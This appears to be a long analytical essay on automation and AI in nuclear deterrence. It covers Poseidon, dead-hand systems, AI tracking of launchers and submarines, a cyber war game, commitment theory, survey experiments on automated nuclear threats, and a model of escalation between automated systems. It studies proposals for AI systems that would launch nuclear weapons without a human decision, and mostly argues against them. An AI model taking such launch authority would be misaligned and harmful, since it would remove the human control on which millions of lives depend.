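If the American navy detected an unfamiliar vehicle moving fast and deep in the Atlantic, it would first want to know what the vehicle was carrying. Russian officials describe Poseidon as a multi-purpose weapon that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads against aircraft carriers, coastal defences and infrastructure, according to Honrada. The conventional and nuclear versions might look and sound the same. Even a radiation detector would be of little help, because Poseidon's reactor gives off radiation whether or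 not the vehicle carries a nuclear warhead.

The Americans could not reliably infer a Poseidon's purpose from its course. One heading for New York might be attacking or have a faulty guidance system, and one circling off the coast might be waiting for orders or lost. In October 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make Soviet submarines near Cuba surface, and the crews could then identify themselves. A Poseidon has no crew to answer, and the Americans would not know how its program responds to a nearby explosion.

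Moscow might not be able to help either. If its controllers had lost contact with the vehicle, they could say over the hotline that they had ordered no attack, but not where it was or what it would do next. An American president would have to consider that Russia would give the same assurance if the attack were real.

William Alberque, a former arms control official at NATO and in the US government, thinks this uncertainty is part of Poseidon's value to Russia, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek account of reporting by The Telegraph. He lists American, British and French nuclear submarine bases among its possible targets. Poseidon is less dangerous in one respect because it is slower than a missile. A radar warning of a missile attack leaves a president a few minutes, but a navy that detected a Poseidon in mid-ocean would have hours to investigate,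 and submarines already at sea could retaliate after the attack.

A Burevestnik test flight could also look like an attack, since the missile might circle for 15 hours and have the range to reach almost anywhere. So far, observers have been able to recognise the tests from the activity around them. In August 2026, Russia restricted flights near Novaya Zemlya and ships gathered in the Barents and Kara seas, according to RMF24. Such signs are reassuring in calm times, but in a crisis a planner would have to consider whether Russia was using a test as cover. A missile that left the closed area because of a steering fault would look exactly like one that left it on purpose.

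### Other uncrewed nuclear weapons

The United States tested reactors for its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, Project Pluto, and cancelled it in 1964. North Korea has announced several tests of Haeil, an underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead. Its state media said one cruised for more than 59 hours in March 2023 before setting off a test warhead. Haeil would travel shorter distances than Poseidon but raises the same questions about whether operators could stay in contact with it and recall it after launch. North Korea has answered these questions no better than Russia has.

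Uncrewed nuclear bombers exist only as an idea. Horowitz reports that Russian sources have speculated about them, while the United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear role for its new B-21. General Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's nuclear command in 2016, said of the aircraft, "I like the man in the loop".

An uncrewed nuclear bomber could stay in the air for weeks if other aircraft refuelled it, because it has no crew to tire. A state with a few vulnerable launchers might feel safer if some of them were always out of reach, and would then have less reason to fire early. But if a fault or a misleading signal occurred far from home, nobody on board could judge what to do. Horowitz doubts that most states will build weapons that weaken their control, but calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat".

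### Finding mobile missiles

Silos don't move, so states that fear a counterforce attack put some of their missiles on trucks and keep them moving. Drones could watch the roads for long periods, and software could search the drones' images for launchers and combine them with radar and satellite data almost as they arrive. The software would help because analysts could never look at that many images by eye.

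Launchers are rare, so a program that searches for them has the same problem with false alarms as missile warning does. In a country with 100 launchers and a million trucks of similar size, a program that recognises 99 per cent of launchers and mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks in a single pass. Following each flagged vehicle for a few days would rule out most of the trucks, but perhaps not decoys built to behave like launchers.

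A correct sighting also goes out of date. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 20 kilometres in any direction during an ICBM's 30-minute flight, which leaves an area of about 1,250 square kilometres to search. Shorter-range weapons, or weapons that receive updates in flight, would reduce this area. Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to track launchers across a whole country simultaneously, send their positions to the weapons and strike before the launchers moved, while the defender was trying to hide them.

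An attacker who fears retaliation needs to destroy nearly all of the defender's launchers. If each launcher independently has a chance p of being found and destroyed, the chance of destroying all n is pⁿ. The figures below are illustrative.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying all, if p is 90% | If p is 95% | If p is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

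If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a very high success rate for any military operation, an attack on 50 would leave two or three on average. Failures may not be independent, since one good decoy or jammed data link could spoil many attacks at once.

The table also shows why better tracking threatens small forces more than large ones. SIPRI expects the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, but thinks that smaller and less varied arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Cheap drones can already reach stationary targets. Ukraine has used drones with AI to hit Russian bomber bases and a warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine mentions uncrewed aircraft.

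### Hunting submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear deterrent to locate. Uncrewed vehicles and seabed sensors could make them easier to find by monitoring narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and reporting what passes through. Machine learning could also help distinguish a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea. According to Horowitz, Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research programme, collected ocean data and tried to train software to track submarines better than people can.

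Seawater would cut a small submarine-hunting drone off from its fleet, just as it would cut Poseidon off from Moscow. If the drone detected a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour and needed six hours to surface, report and bring in an aircraft, the submarine could by then be up to 60 kilometres away. The drone could follow the submarine instead, but it would need to be quiet, and small drones carry little power. Horowitz concludes that hunting even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. Better software would help least with power and underwater communication.

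An autonomous vehicle that hunts submarines can frighten a crew even if it tracks badly. Sailors on a missile submarine who hear a small vehicle behind them cannot tell whether it is armed, or whether its owner is preparing a first strike or looking for something else.

### Missile defence and cyber operations

Missile defence can look like part of a first strike even if its owner built it only for protection. A defence that can stop 20 warheads makes little difference to an attack with 300, but if a first strike left the victim with 15, it might stop them all. A planner therefore has to consider an opponent's tracking software, accurate conventional missiles and interceptors together. SIPRI expects autonomy to worsen the destabilising effects of several of these technologies, including missile defence.

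A cyber operation could in theory stop an order from reaching the missiles without damaging them, but this is much harder than breaking into an ordinary network. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and warns that trying to do so in a crisis could cause confusion and miscalculation. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery, and an owner who finds and repairs the flaw has no reason to tell anyone.

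### A war game about hacked nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people behave when they believe such an operation would work. They ran a war game with 580 players, mostly Americans, in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other places in several countries. About 16 per cent of players considered themselves nuclear experts. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region. In a second, separate crisis, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

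The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber weapon against the neighbour's NC3, some learned that the neighbour had one against theirs, some were in both positions and some in neither. The descriptions of the two weapons were almost identical. Each had "a high probability of success" and would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear attacks for an unknown time.

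| Situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used their cyber weapon in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had a cyber weapon, and vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and in the second only teams with a cyber weapon did. The four groups averaged fewer than 29 teams each, so 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent about three. The gap between six and three could easily be luck, but the difference between teams with and without a cyber weapon probably isn't. If the weapon had no effect, the chance that all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons were in the two groups that had it would be about 1 in 500.

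The cyber weapon seems to have made players bolder. Their most common reason for using it was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and 4 planned other attacks without it. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had no cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

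Vulnerable teams, by contrast, did not rush to fire before they lost control. Among players on teams that were only vulnerable, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. But some teams tried to work around it by removing people from the process or delegating authority. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another gave lower commanders the authority to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour about it. Under those orders, a cyber operation by the neighbour could have led to a nuclear launch even if nobody had fired a missile. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams made such choices, but do not say how many.

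The players faced no live opponent, so no team found out how the neighbour would have reacted. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, and say it would be unlikely to work unless a state's NC3 was highly centralised and had few back-ups. The game is better evidence of how confidence affects people than of how well hacking works. Real leaders would get warnings from their own specialists, but a proud agency might also tell them that the operation could not fail.

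### Do frightened states automate more?

The vulnerable teams' plans fit an argument that Horowitz develops from his 2019 work with Scharre and Velez-Green. A state that expects to lose its missiles or leaders in the first hour may accept the risk of a fault in a dead hand or an uncrewed bomber, because it would otherwise have no deterrent. A state confident in its second strike would take on the same risk for little gain. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by such systems than the United States is.

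Horowitz describes three periods in people's trust of a new technology. At first they trust it more than it deserves, and automation bias is at its worst. After disappointments they trust it less than it deserves, as Union generals did with breech-loading rifles in the American Civil War. Eventually their trust matches its performance. A frightened state is more likely to adopt a system in the first period because it feels it cannot wait for the third.

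The form of government may have the same effect. An autocrat who doubts that officers would obey a launch order might prefer a machine that cannot refuse. But the autocrat may also dislike giving up control, even to a machine, so it is uncertain whether autocrats would favor automation.

There are good reasons to expect even frightened states to show restraint. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them. Leaders dislike limiting their own options. Horowitz points out that some arguments about the danger assume governments will act against these habits.

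Russia is a difficult case for the theory because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet has gone furthest with uncrewed nuclear weapons of intercontinental range. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness compared with the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is a different concern from fear of losing its second strike. Putin's explanation, missile defence, fits the theory better if Russian planners were thinking of the defences the United States might have in twenty years. National prestige and the interests of weapons designers may also have played a part, and neither has much to do with second-strike confidence.

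### When the estimate is wrong

This argument depends on what a state believes about its opponent's abilities, and that belief can be far from the truth. Suppose state A has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of state B's 50 mobile launchers. By the table above, A has a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying them all. B's analysts see A's drones, read its advertisements for tracking software and put the chance for each launcher at 99 per cent. They conclude that A has a 61 per cent chance of disarming their country.

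B's leaders now have reason to disperse the launchers at the first sign of a crisis, let local commanders fire if they lose contact, and perhaps build a weapon that needs no crew or orders. A's satellites detect the launchers leaving their bases. A's leaders had no plan to attack, but they may mistake the movement for preparations to fire and decide to use their tracking system while it might still work. B's precautions against a capability that A did not have would then have caused the attack that B feared.

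SIPRI thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably partly a response to advanced American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become increasingly autonomous. Building more warheads is a safer response than building a dead hand, but it too gives the United States a reason to improve its counterforce capabilities.

A could make the opposite mistake. If its leaders believed the 99 per cent figure, they might order an attack in a crisis and expect it to succeed. At the true rate of 90 per cent, about five launchers would survive, and B would have strong reason to fire them. The players with cyber weapons were just as confident, on weaker evidence.

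As with warning systems, an enemy could also use the facts that would correct these mistakes, such as how often A's software loses track of a launcher or how B hides its launchers. Public demonstrations tend to make the error worse, because a film of a drone following one launcher doesn't show whether A could follow fifty at once. To judge the danger correctly, B would need to know how many launchers A can follow at once, for how long, and how quickly A's weapons could reach them.

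## Using automation to make a nuclear threat credible

States usually hide how they have automated their nuclear forces, because an enemy could exploit the details. But a state might instead announce that a machine will launch nuclear weapons if an opponent crosses a certain line. It would hope the opponent believes that a machine would carry out the threat, even if the opponent doubts that a human leader would. The reasoning comes from American strategists of the 1950s and 1960s, who wanted to persuade the Soviet Union that the United States would risk its own cities to defend its allies.

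### Why a leader's threat may sound hollow

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling compares the defence of California with the defence of France. Nobody doubted that American troops would fight for California, but he had heard French people doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia if Russia attacked France. Their doubt was reasonable, because once Soviet troops were in Paris, an American nuclear attack would have brought Soviet warheads down on American cities without freeing anyone. A president who had promised to retaliate would have had every reason to break the promise, and Soviet leaders could work this out beforehand.

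Schelling's remedy was to give up the choice in advance. If an army burns the bridge behind it, it can no longer retreat, and its enemy has to expect a fight. The enemy then has what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. Schelling's later reminiscence, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, traces the idea to his time as a graduate student, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself.

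The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver would rather lose than crash, so each will swerve if certain that the other will not. A driver can create that certainty by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it and still has time to swerve. If both drivers throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

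A nuclear threat can also work when the leader keeps some choice about carrying it out. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." A leader who would never order a nuclear attack can still put forces on alert, send troops into a disputed city or give local commanders more authority. Each step slightly raises the chance that war will start through an accident, panic or disobedience. The opponent only has to believe that the leader might fail to prevent nuclear war.

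Leaders have claimed that their response would be automatic when they could still choose. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word. Schelling remarks that the Soviet Union may not have had any missiles that could hit Washington at the time. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, although his own policy was to match the response to the provocation. Schelling thought that Kennedy might have meant it. But neither leader had an automatic system to carry out his threat, and Schelling expected the Soviets to assume that, when the moment came, the Americans would reconsider and give them what his children called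 "one more chance".

### The doomsday machine

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine extract from the RAND Corporation strategist's 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes an imaginary device, buried thousands of feet underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory. Nobody could stop it, so a Soviet leader who ordered an attack would also be ordering the death of the Soviet population.

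Kahn then considered using the machine to deter lesser offences. The United States would publish a detailed code of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world if it detected a violation. He pointed out that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

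Kahn rejected the doomsday machine, mainly because nobody could control it. According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The machine would do well on the first four, but he listed coding errors as an important technical problem. He objected that if deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people and that it "kills them too automatically". He had worried that some colonel might take up the idea, and was surprised that everyone he asked disliked it. He also thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would not build one because both were broadly content with the existing order, which is not true of a state that wants to change its borders.

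### A small model

Suppose state A has drawn a red line and says that an armed machine will fire if anyone crosses it. State B, the challenger, gains G if it crosses the line and nothing happens, and loses L if A uses nuclear weapons. B believes with probability q that the machine really is armed. An armed machine fires with probability r after a crossing, and without one, A's human leaders would use nuclear weapons with probability h. For B, the chance that a crossing leads to nuclear use is then

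p = qr + (1 − q)h

B's expected result from crossing is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, and the threat deters B, when

qr + (1 − q)h > G / (G + L)

Let G be 1 and L be 19, so that B will accept a risk of up to 1/20, or 5 per cent. Let h be 0.02, because A's leaders would almost certainly back away from nuclear war, and let r be 0.9. If B is sure that there is no machine, it faces a 2 per cent risk and crosses. The threat deters B if 0.02 + 0.88q exceeds 0.05, which happens when q is above about 3.4 per cent, so B can be deterred even if it thinks A is very probably lying.

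| B's gain (G) and loss (L) | Risk of nuclear use that B will accept | Belief in the machine needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 99 | 1% | None, because the human threat is enough |
| 1 and 19 | 5% | 3.4% |
| 5 and 19 | 21% | 21% |
| 19 and 19 | 50% | 55% |

A machine therefore makes a difference only when B cares enough to ignore the human threat but not so much that it would accept a very high risk. B's stakes are usually higher when it is defending an ally or its own territory, so an automated threat that deters a half-hearted intervention may not deter a determined one. The result also depends on r. If B suspects that even an armed machine would fire only 30 per cent of the time, the required belief in the second row rises from 3.4 to about 11 per cent.

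The machine could also launch by mistake. Suppose that without it, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone crosses A's line, and a 2 per cent chance (h) that A responds with nuclear weapons. The yearly chance of nuclear use over the dispute is then 0.2 per cent. If an announced machine deterred every crossing, the remaining risk would be a mistaken launch, so the machine would make nuclear use less likely only if it fired by mistake less than once in 500 years on average. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's median estimate for a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia, with people making the decision, was 0.9 per cent a year, more than four times that rate. A government that cares more about winning the dispute than about avoiding nuclear war might still accept the machine.

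### Secret machines and bluffs

A's threat deters B if B believes that A has armed a machine, but the danger depends on whether A has actually done so. The table uses the figures from the second row above.

| | B thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine is armed | B thinks there is no machine |
|---|---|---|
| A has armed a machine | B stays back; a mistaken launch remains possible | B crosses, expecting a 2% risk, and faces a 90% risk |
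| A has no machine | B stays back until it learns the truth | B crosses and faces a 2% risk |

Keeping an armed machine secret is the worst choice for both sides, because A risks accidents and B crosses the line without knowing what will happen. This happens in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. In an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, recalls that the film's Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling the world about it, and a single bomber sent by a rogue American commander triggers it. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, but built it mainly to reassure its own leaders.

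A bluff, shown in the bottom left cell, is tempting because it deters B with no risk of a mistaken launch, so B should distrust any announcement. Suppose B initially sees a 1 per cent chance that a state in A's position would arm such a machine, and assumes that any state that had armed one would announce it. An announcement proves that the machine exists if no state without one would bluff, but if all of them would, B's belief stays at 1 per cent, which is too low to deter it. By Bayes' rule, an announcement raises B's belief above the 3.4 per cent needed to deter it only if fewer than about 29 per cent of the states without a machine would claim to have one.

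*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists some reasons why B might believe A anyway. A leader who announces the system publicly puts his or her reputation at stake, and B will doubt A's later claims if it catches A in a lie. The claim may be more plausible if A's leader is an autocrat known to distrust the army, or if A is losing a war. B's spies or electronic eavesdropping may also turn up evidence, and recent progress in AI makes it easy to believe that A could build the system. But B, like Horowitz, knows that leaders dislike giving up control, which makes A's claim harder to believe.

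### Why software is a poor steering wheel

Software is harder to see than a steering wheel lying on the road, and easier to change back. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that A would refuse to show its source code, because B might find a weakness in it. Even if A did show the code, B could not easily tell whether that program was the one connected to the missiles, or whether it would still be connected the next day. A could replace it without leaving any trace that B could see from outside.

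Any sensible state would want to be able to override an automated launch system in case of a false alarm. But if A's leaders can stop the machine, B will expect them to do so when the alternative is losing their own cities. The value of r then falls towards h, and the announcement adds little to the threat's credibility. If A removes the override to make the threat convincing, it also loses its protection against false alarms caused by a cloud, a faulty chip or a training tape.

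A demonstration helps only if the other side understands it. American intelligence saw nothing remarkable in the Soviet test of Perimeter's command rocket in November 1984. A would have to explain what its test was for, and even then B would learn only that the equipment could fire, not whether A had switched it on or given up the power to stop it.

A government could publish the trigger and the fact that the system was active while hiding the code and the sensors' weak points. North Korea's 2022 law does roughly this on paper. Foreign planners have to judge for themselves how likely it is that a mechanism exists to carry out the law, and since they have much to lose, even a low estimate may make them cautious.

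### Crossing the line by mistake

Schelling argued that arranging to have no choice would be sensible if the Soviets understood what would follow from breaking the rules and had control over themselves. B can fail the first condition by misunderstanding the trigger, and the second if an officer disobeys or a pilot gets lost.

The trigger is hard to define well. If it is precise, B knows how far it can go and may do everything just short of it, for instance by sending weapons and advisers instead of aircraft. If it is vague, B has to guess what will set it off. B may also set off the machine while trying to respect the line. Suppose A's machine fires if its sensors detect enemy strike aircraft, and B sends only transport planes to evacuate civilians. If the software mistakes 1 transport in 1,000 for a bomber, 500 flights carry about a 39 per cent chance of at least one mistake, and one is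 enough to make the machine fire. If a human leader were in charge, B could telephone and explain the flights before they took off. An explanation would not change how the software classifies the radar signal, so it would help only if somebody on A's side could and would intervene. But A's threat was convincing only because nobody could intervene.

A state that uses automation to make a nuclear threat credible would have to tell its rival more about the system, including which radars and command posts are connected to it, than a state that only wants to protect its second strike.

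Schelling suggests limiting the harm by making the automatic response smaller. In a footnote, he mentions armoured vehicles used for riot control, where the threat to fire their guns is too extreme to be credible. A mildly electrified bumper protects them better because it works without anyone's decision and hurts nobody badly. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a mild shock, but automatic sanctions or an automatic conventional response would follow the same principle.

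### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people react to automated nuclear threats in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Most discussion of such threats rests on theory and films. Participants read a story set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Everyone first read that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons.

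Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had used missiles or strike aircraft. In one variant, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, AI systems would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO's action. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the second variant, that the automated system was on.

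The first sample, in September 2023, consisted of 800 British citizens, about half of whom read each variant. An explicit threat of either kind was more believable than the vague one. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, while support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation strengthened the effect. People who read the automated variant put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other variant, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

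The first questionnaire stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A real threat might be less explicit, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other variant, then repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 citizens. In October 2024 they gave the milder wording to 117 members of parliament. Because this group was small, each MP read both variants, in random order.

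| Compared with a threat under human control, the automated threat… | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| was more believable | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% and 38.5%) |
| made people less willing to cross the line | Yes | In that direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| made people expect an accidental launch more | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

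Automation reliably made the threat more believable to the public but did not reliably make people back down. Among MPs, it increased support for backing down by nine percentage points, or about ten of the 117 MPs, without making the threat more believable. Their opposition to crossing the line shifted by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and that they preferred to avoid the worst case. The model above cannot produce this result, because in it a 39 per cent risk is equally bad whether or not B is sure of the figure. MPs may also have thought an automatic launch system would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

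The MPs' answers also cast doubt on the numbers in the model. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 40 per cent under both explicit threats, so for them r and h were nearly equal, and the machine added almost nothing to the risk they perceived. Surveys measure such probabilities only crudely, and respondents may have said 40 per cent to mean "quite possibly". But if leaders really thought Putin was that likely to fire, a threat from him alone would have most of the effect of an automated one.

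The experiments also left out the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is convincing the other side that the system exists and is on. Participants were told this as a fact, whereas a real government would have to judge it from rumours and speeches. The results therefore describe what such a system might gain its owner if the other side already believed in it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a reasonable suspicion might be enough to make leaders consider backing down, which fits the low threshold in the model. But they did not vary the degree of certainty, so their data cannot show how quickly the effect fades as doubt grows. They call the changes of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest.

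Nuclear threats also had drawbacks for the country that made them. In the first experiment, explicit threats made British citizens see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for much higher defence spending and reduced support for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not make these reactions noticeably stronger, perhaps because they were already strong. Pakistan's attempt to hold territory under the protection of its nuclear weapons also went badly. When it moved troops into the Kargil area of Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999, India fought back rather than accept the change.

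Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO governments to rehearse their response to an automated threat and to warn that building such a system would bring sanctions. They also want NATO countries not to build one themselves.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists proposed an automated launch system for the United States (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*). They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

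Lowther and McGiffin list three ways to cope without an automated launch. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could invest in intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could station its own fast-arriving missiles near its rivals, hoping to frighten them into arms control. Their fourth option is an AI-based system. The president would decide beforehand which response should follow which kind of attack, and the AI would detect the attack, pick the response and direct the launch. They note that this goes further than Perimeter because the system would assess the incoming threat itself.

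Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that Lowther and McGiffin wanted to give AI control of the launch button. This fairly describes the fourth option they discuss, but their own article is more hesitant. They write that AI "is no panacea" and that, since nobody can practise nuclear war, a program cannot learn it by playing thousands of rounds, as programs learned the board game Go. They also say they are mainly concerned about the shrinking time for decisions, not about which option the United States chooses.

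A month later, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien published the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019). It argues that the new Russian weapons hardly change the warning problem. A hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ICBM over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon could not reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could already have hit Washington during the Cold War.

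O'Brien also doubts that a program could cope with the evidence it would receive. An enemy would feed the sensors misleading data before a war, and conventional fighting would destroy many of the sensors. A Go program always has complete and accurate information about the board, whereas a launch system might have to tell a dead radar from a jammed one. Progress in AI since 2019 has weakened the case for O'Brien's general scepticism about what computers can do, but this objection still holds because better software does not restore data that the enemy has destroyed or faked. He also argues that people must make the decisions that kill millions, because a machine cannot be held accountable for them. He would rather spend money on mobile command posts, give submarine commanders sealed letters like the British ones, or make sure that the next presidential aircraft can refuel in the air.

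The proposal has less to do with Schelling's problem than its title suggests. Few people doubt that an American president would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the United States. Lowther and McGiffin fear that the president might be dead or respond too late. Better communications and submarines at sea could address that while leaving the decision to a person. An automatic launch system would not stop the incoming warheads, so it would save American lives only by deterring the attack.

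Lowther and McGiffin also state that, after learning about Perimeter, the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. This would be the best example of a dead hand changing a rival's behaviour if it were well documented, but they cite no document or date. Blair's public account of Perimeter appeared only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

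Their idea has not become American policy. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the 2025 fiscal year defence act calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

### Medvedev, Trump and the "Dead Hand"

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought up the Dead Hand in a quarrel with President Trump on social media. Meduza's *Trump orders two nuclear submarines to appropriate regions* (2025) recounts that Trump had given Russia until 8 August to end its invasion of Ukraine or face new sanctions. Medvedev replied on X that each new ultimatum was "a threat and a step towards war" between Russia and the United States. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025) reports that on 31 July Trump called Medvedev a "failed former President"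 and told him to "watch his words".

Trump had also mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India. Medvedev answered on Telegram that Trump should recall his favourite films about the walking dead and remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The German broadcaster DW translates his description of the system as "fabled", while in NDTV's *After Dead Hand threat Donald Trump moves two nuclear submarines near Russia* he adds that it "doesn't even exist". In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces had said that it existed.

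On Friday 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were "more than just that". He added that words can have unintended consequences, according to SpaceWar. The Moscow Times' *Trump deploys nuclear submarines in row with Russia* (2025) notes that he did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, or which of Medvedev's remarks had prompted the order. The United States always has nuclear-armed submarines on patrol, so his order may have changed little. Some news coverage was more definite than Trump had been. NDTV's headline placed the submarines near Russia, and DW corrected an earlier version of its report that had misstated where they were going.

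Medvedev named no red line, did not claim that Russia had activated anything and, in one translation, denied that the system existed, so the exchange did not test commitment theory. By Schelling's standard it was a display, like Khrushchev's chorus in 1959. The public record contains no sign that it won Russia anything. Trump did not withdraw his ultimatum and replied by announcing a submarine movement, although he may have been reacting to the insults rather than to the Dead Hand. *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025) reports that on the following Monday the Kremlin played down the submarines and urged restraint in talk about nuclear weapons.

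## How automated systems on two sides can escalate against each other

People chose every step in the days-long quarrel between Trump and Medvedev, so Moscow could end it by urging restraint. An exchange could move faster, and with less thought, if each side had software that watched the other's forces and adjusted its own. Suppose state A, nervous in a crisis, sends drones to watch state B's coast. B's software classifies heavy surveillance as a sign of attack, so it switches on radars and recommends moving missile launchers out of their shelters. A's satellites detect the launchers, A's software classifies them as a sign of attack too, and A sends more drones. This escalation is inadvertent, because neither program has malfunctioned and each side meant its moves as precautions.

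### A simple model

Let A answer each step by B with a step *a* times as large, and let B answer each step by A with one *b* times as large. If A starts with a step of 1, B answers with b, A answers that with ab, and so on. As long as ab is less than 1, A's steps add up to

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab)

and B's add up to b/(1 − ab).

Suppose A starts with 100 drones, and a and b are both 0.8. B answers with 80, A adds 64, B adds 51, and the replies shrink until the exchange settles. Both rules look restrained because each side always sends fewer drones than the other just sent, but A ends up with 278 drones instead of 100. The figures in the table are illustrative.

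| | a | b | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What A expects if it thinks b is 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 132 | 39 |
| What happens if b is 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 278 | 222 |
| A halves its replies | 0.4 | 0.8 | 147 | 118 |
| Both sides send more than they face | 1.1 | 1.1 | No limit | No limit |

In the last row ab is 1.21, so every reply is larger than the one before. After ten replies A would have sent about 3,400 drones. If ab is exactly 1, the replies stay the same size and never stop.

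The first two rows show the effect of a wrong belief. A expected B to send 39 drones and now faces 222. A's officers may conclude that B was preparing to attack all along, although B has only replied to A. If they then raise A's replies from 0.8 to 1.25, ab reaches 1 and the exchange no longer settles.

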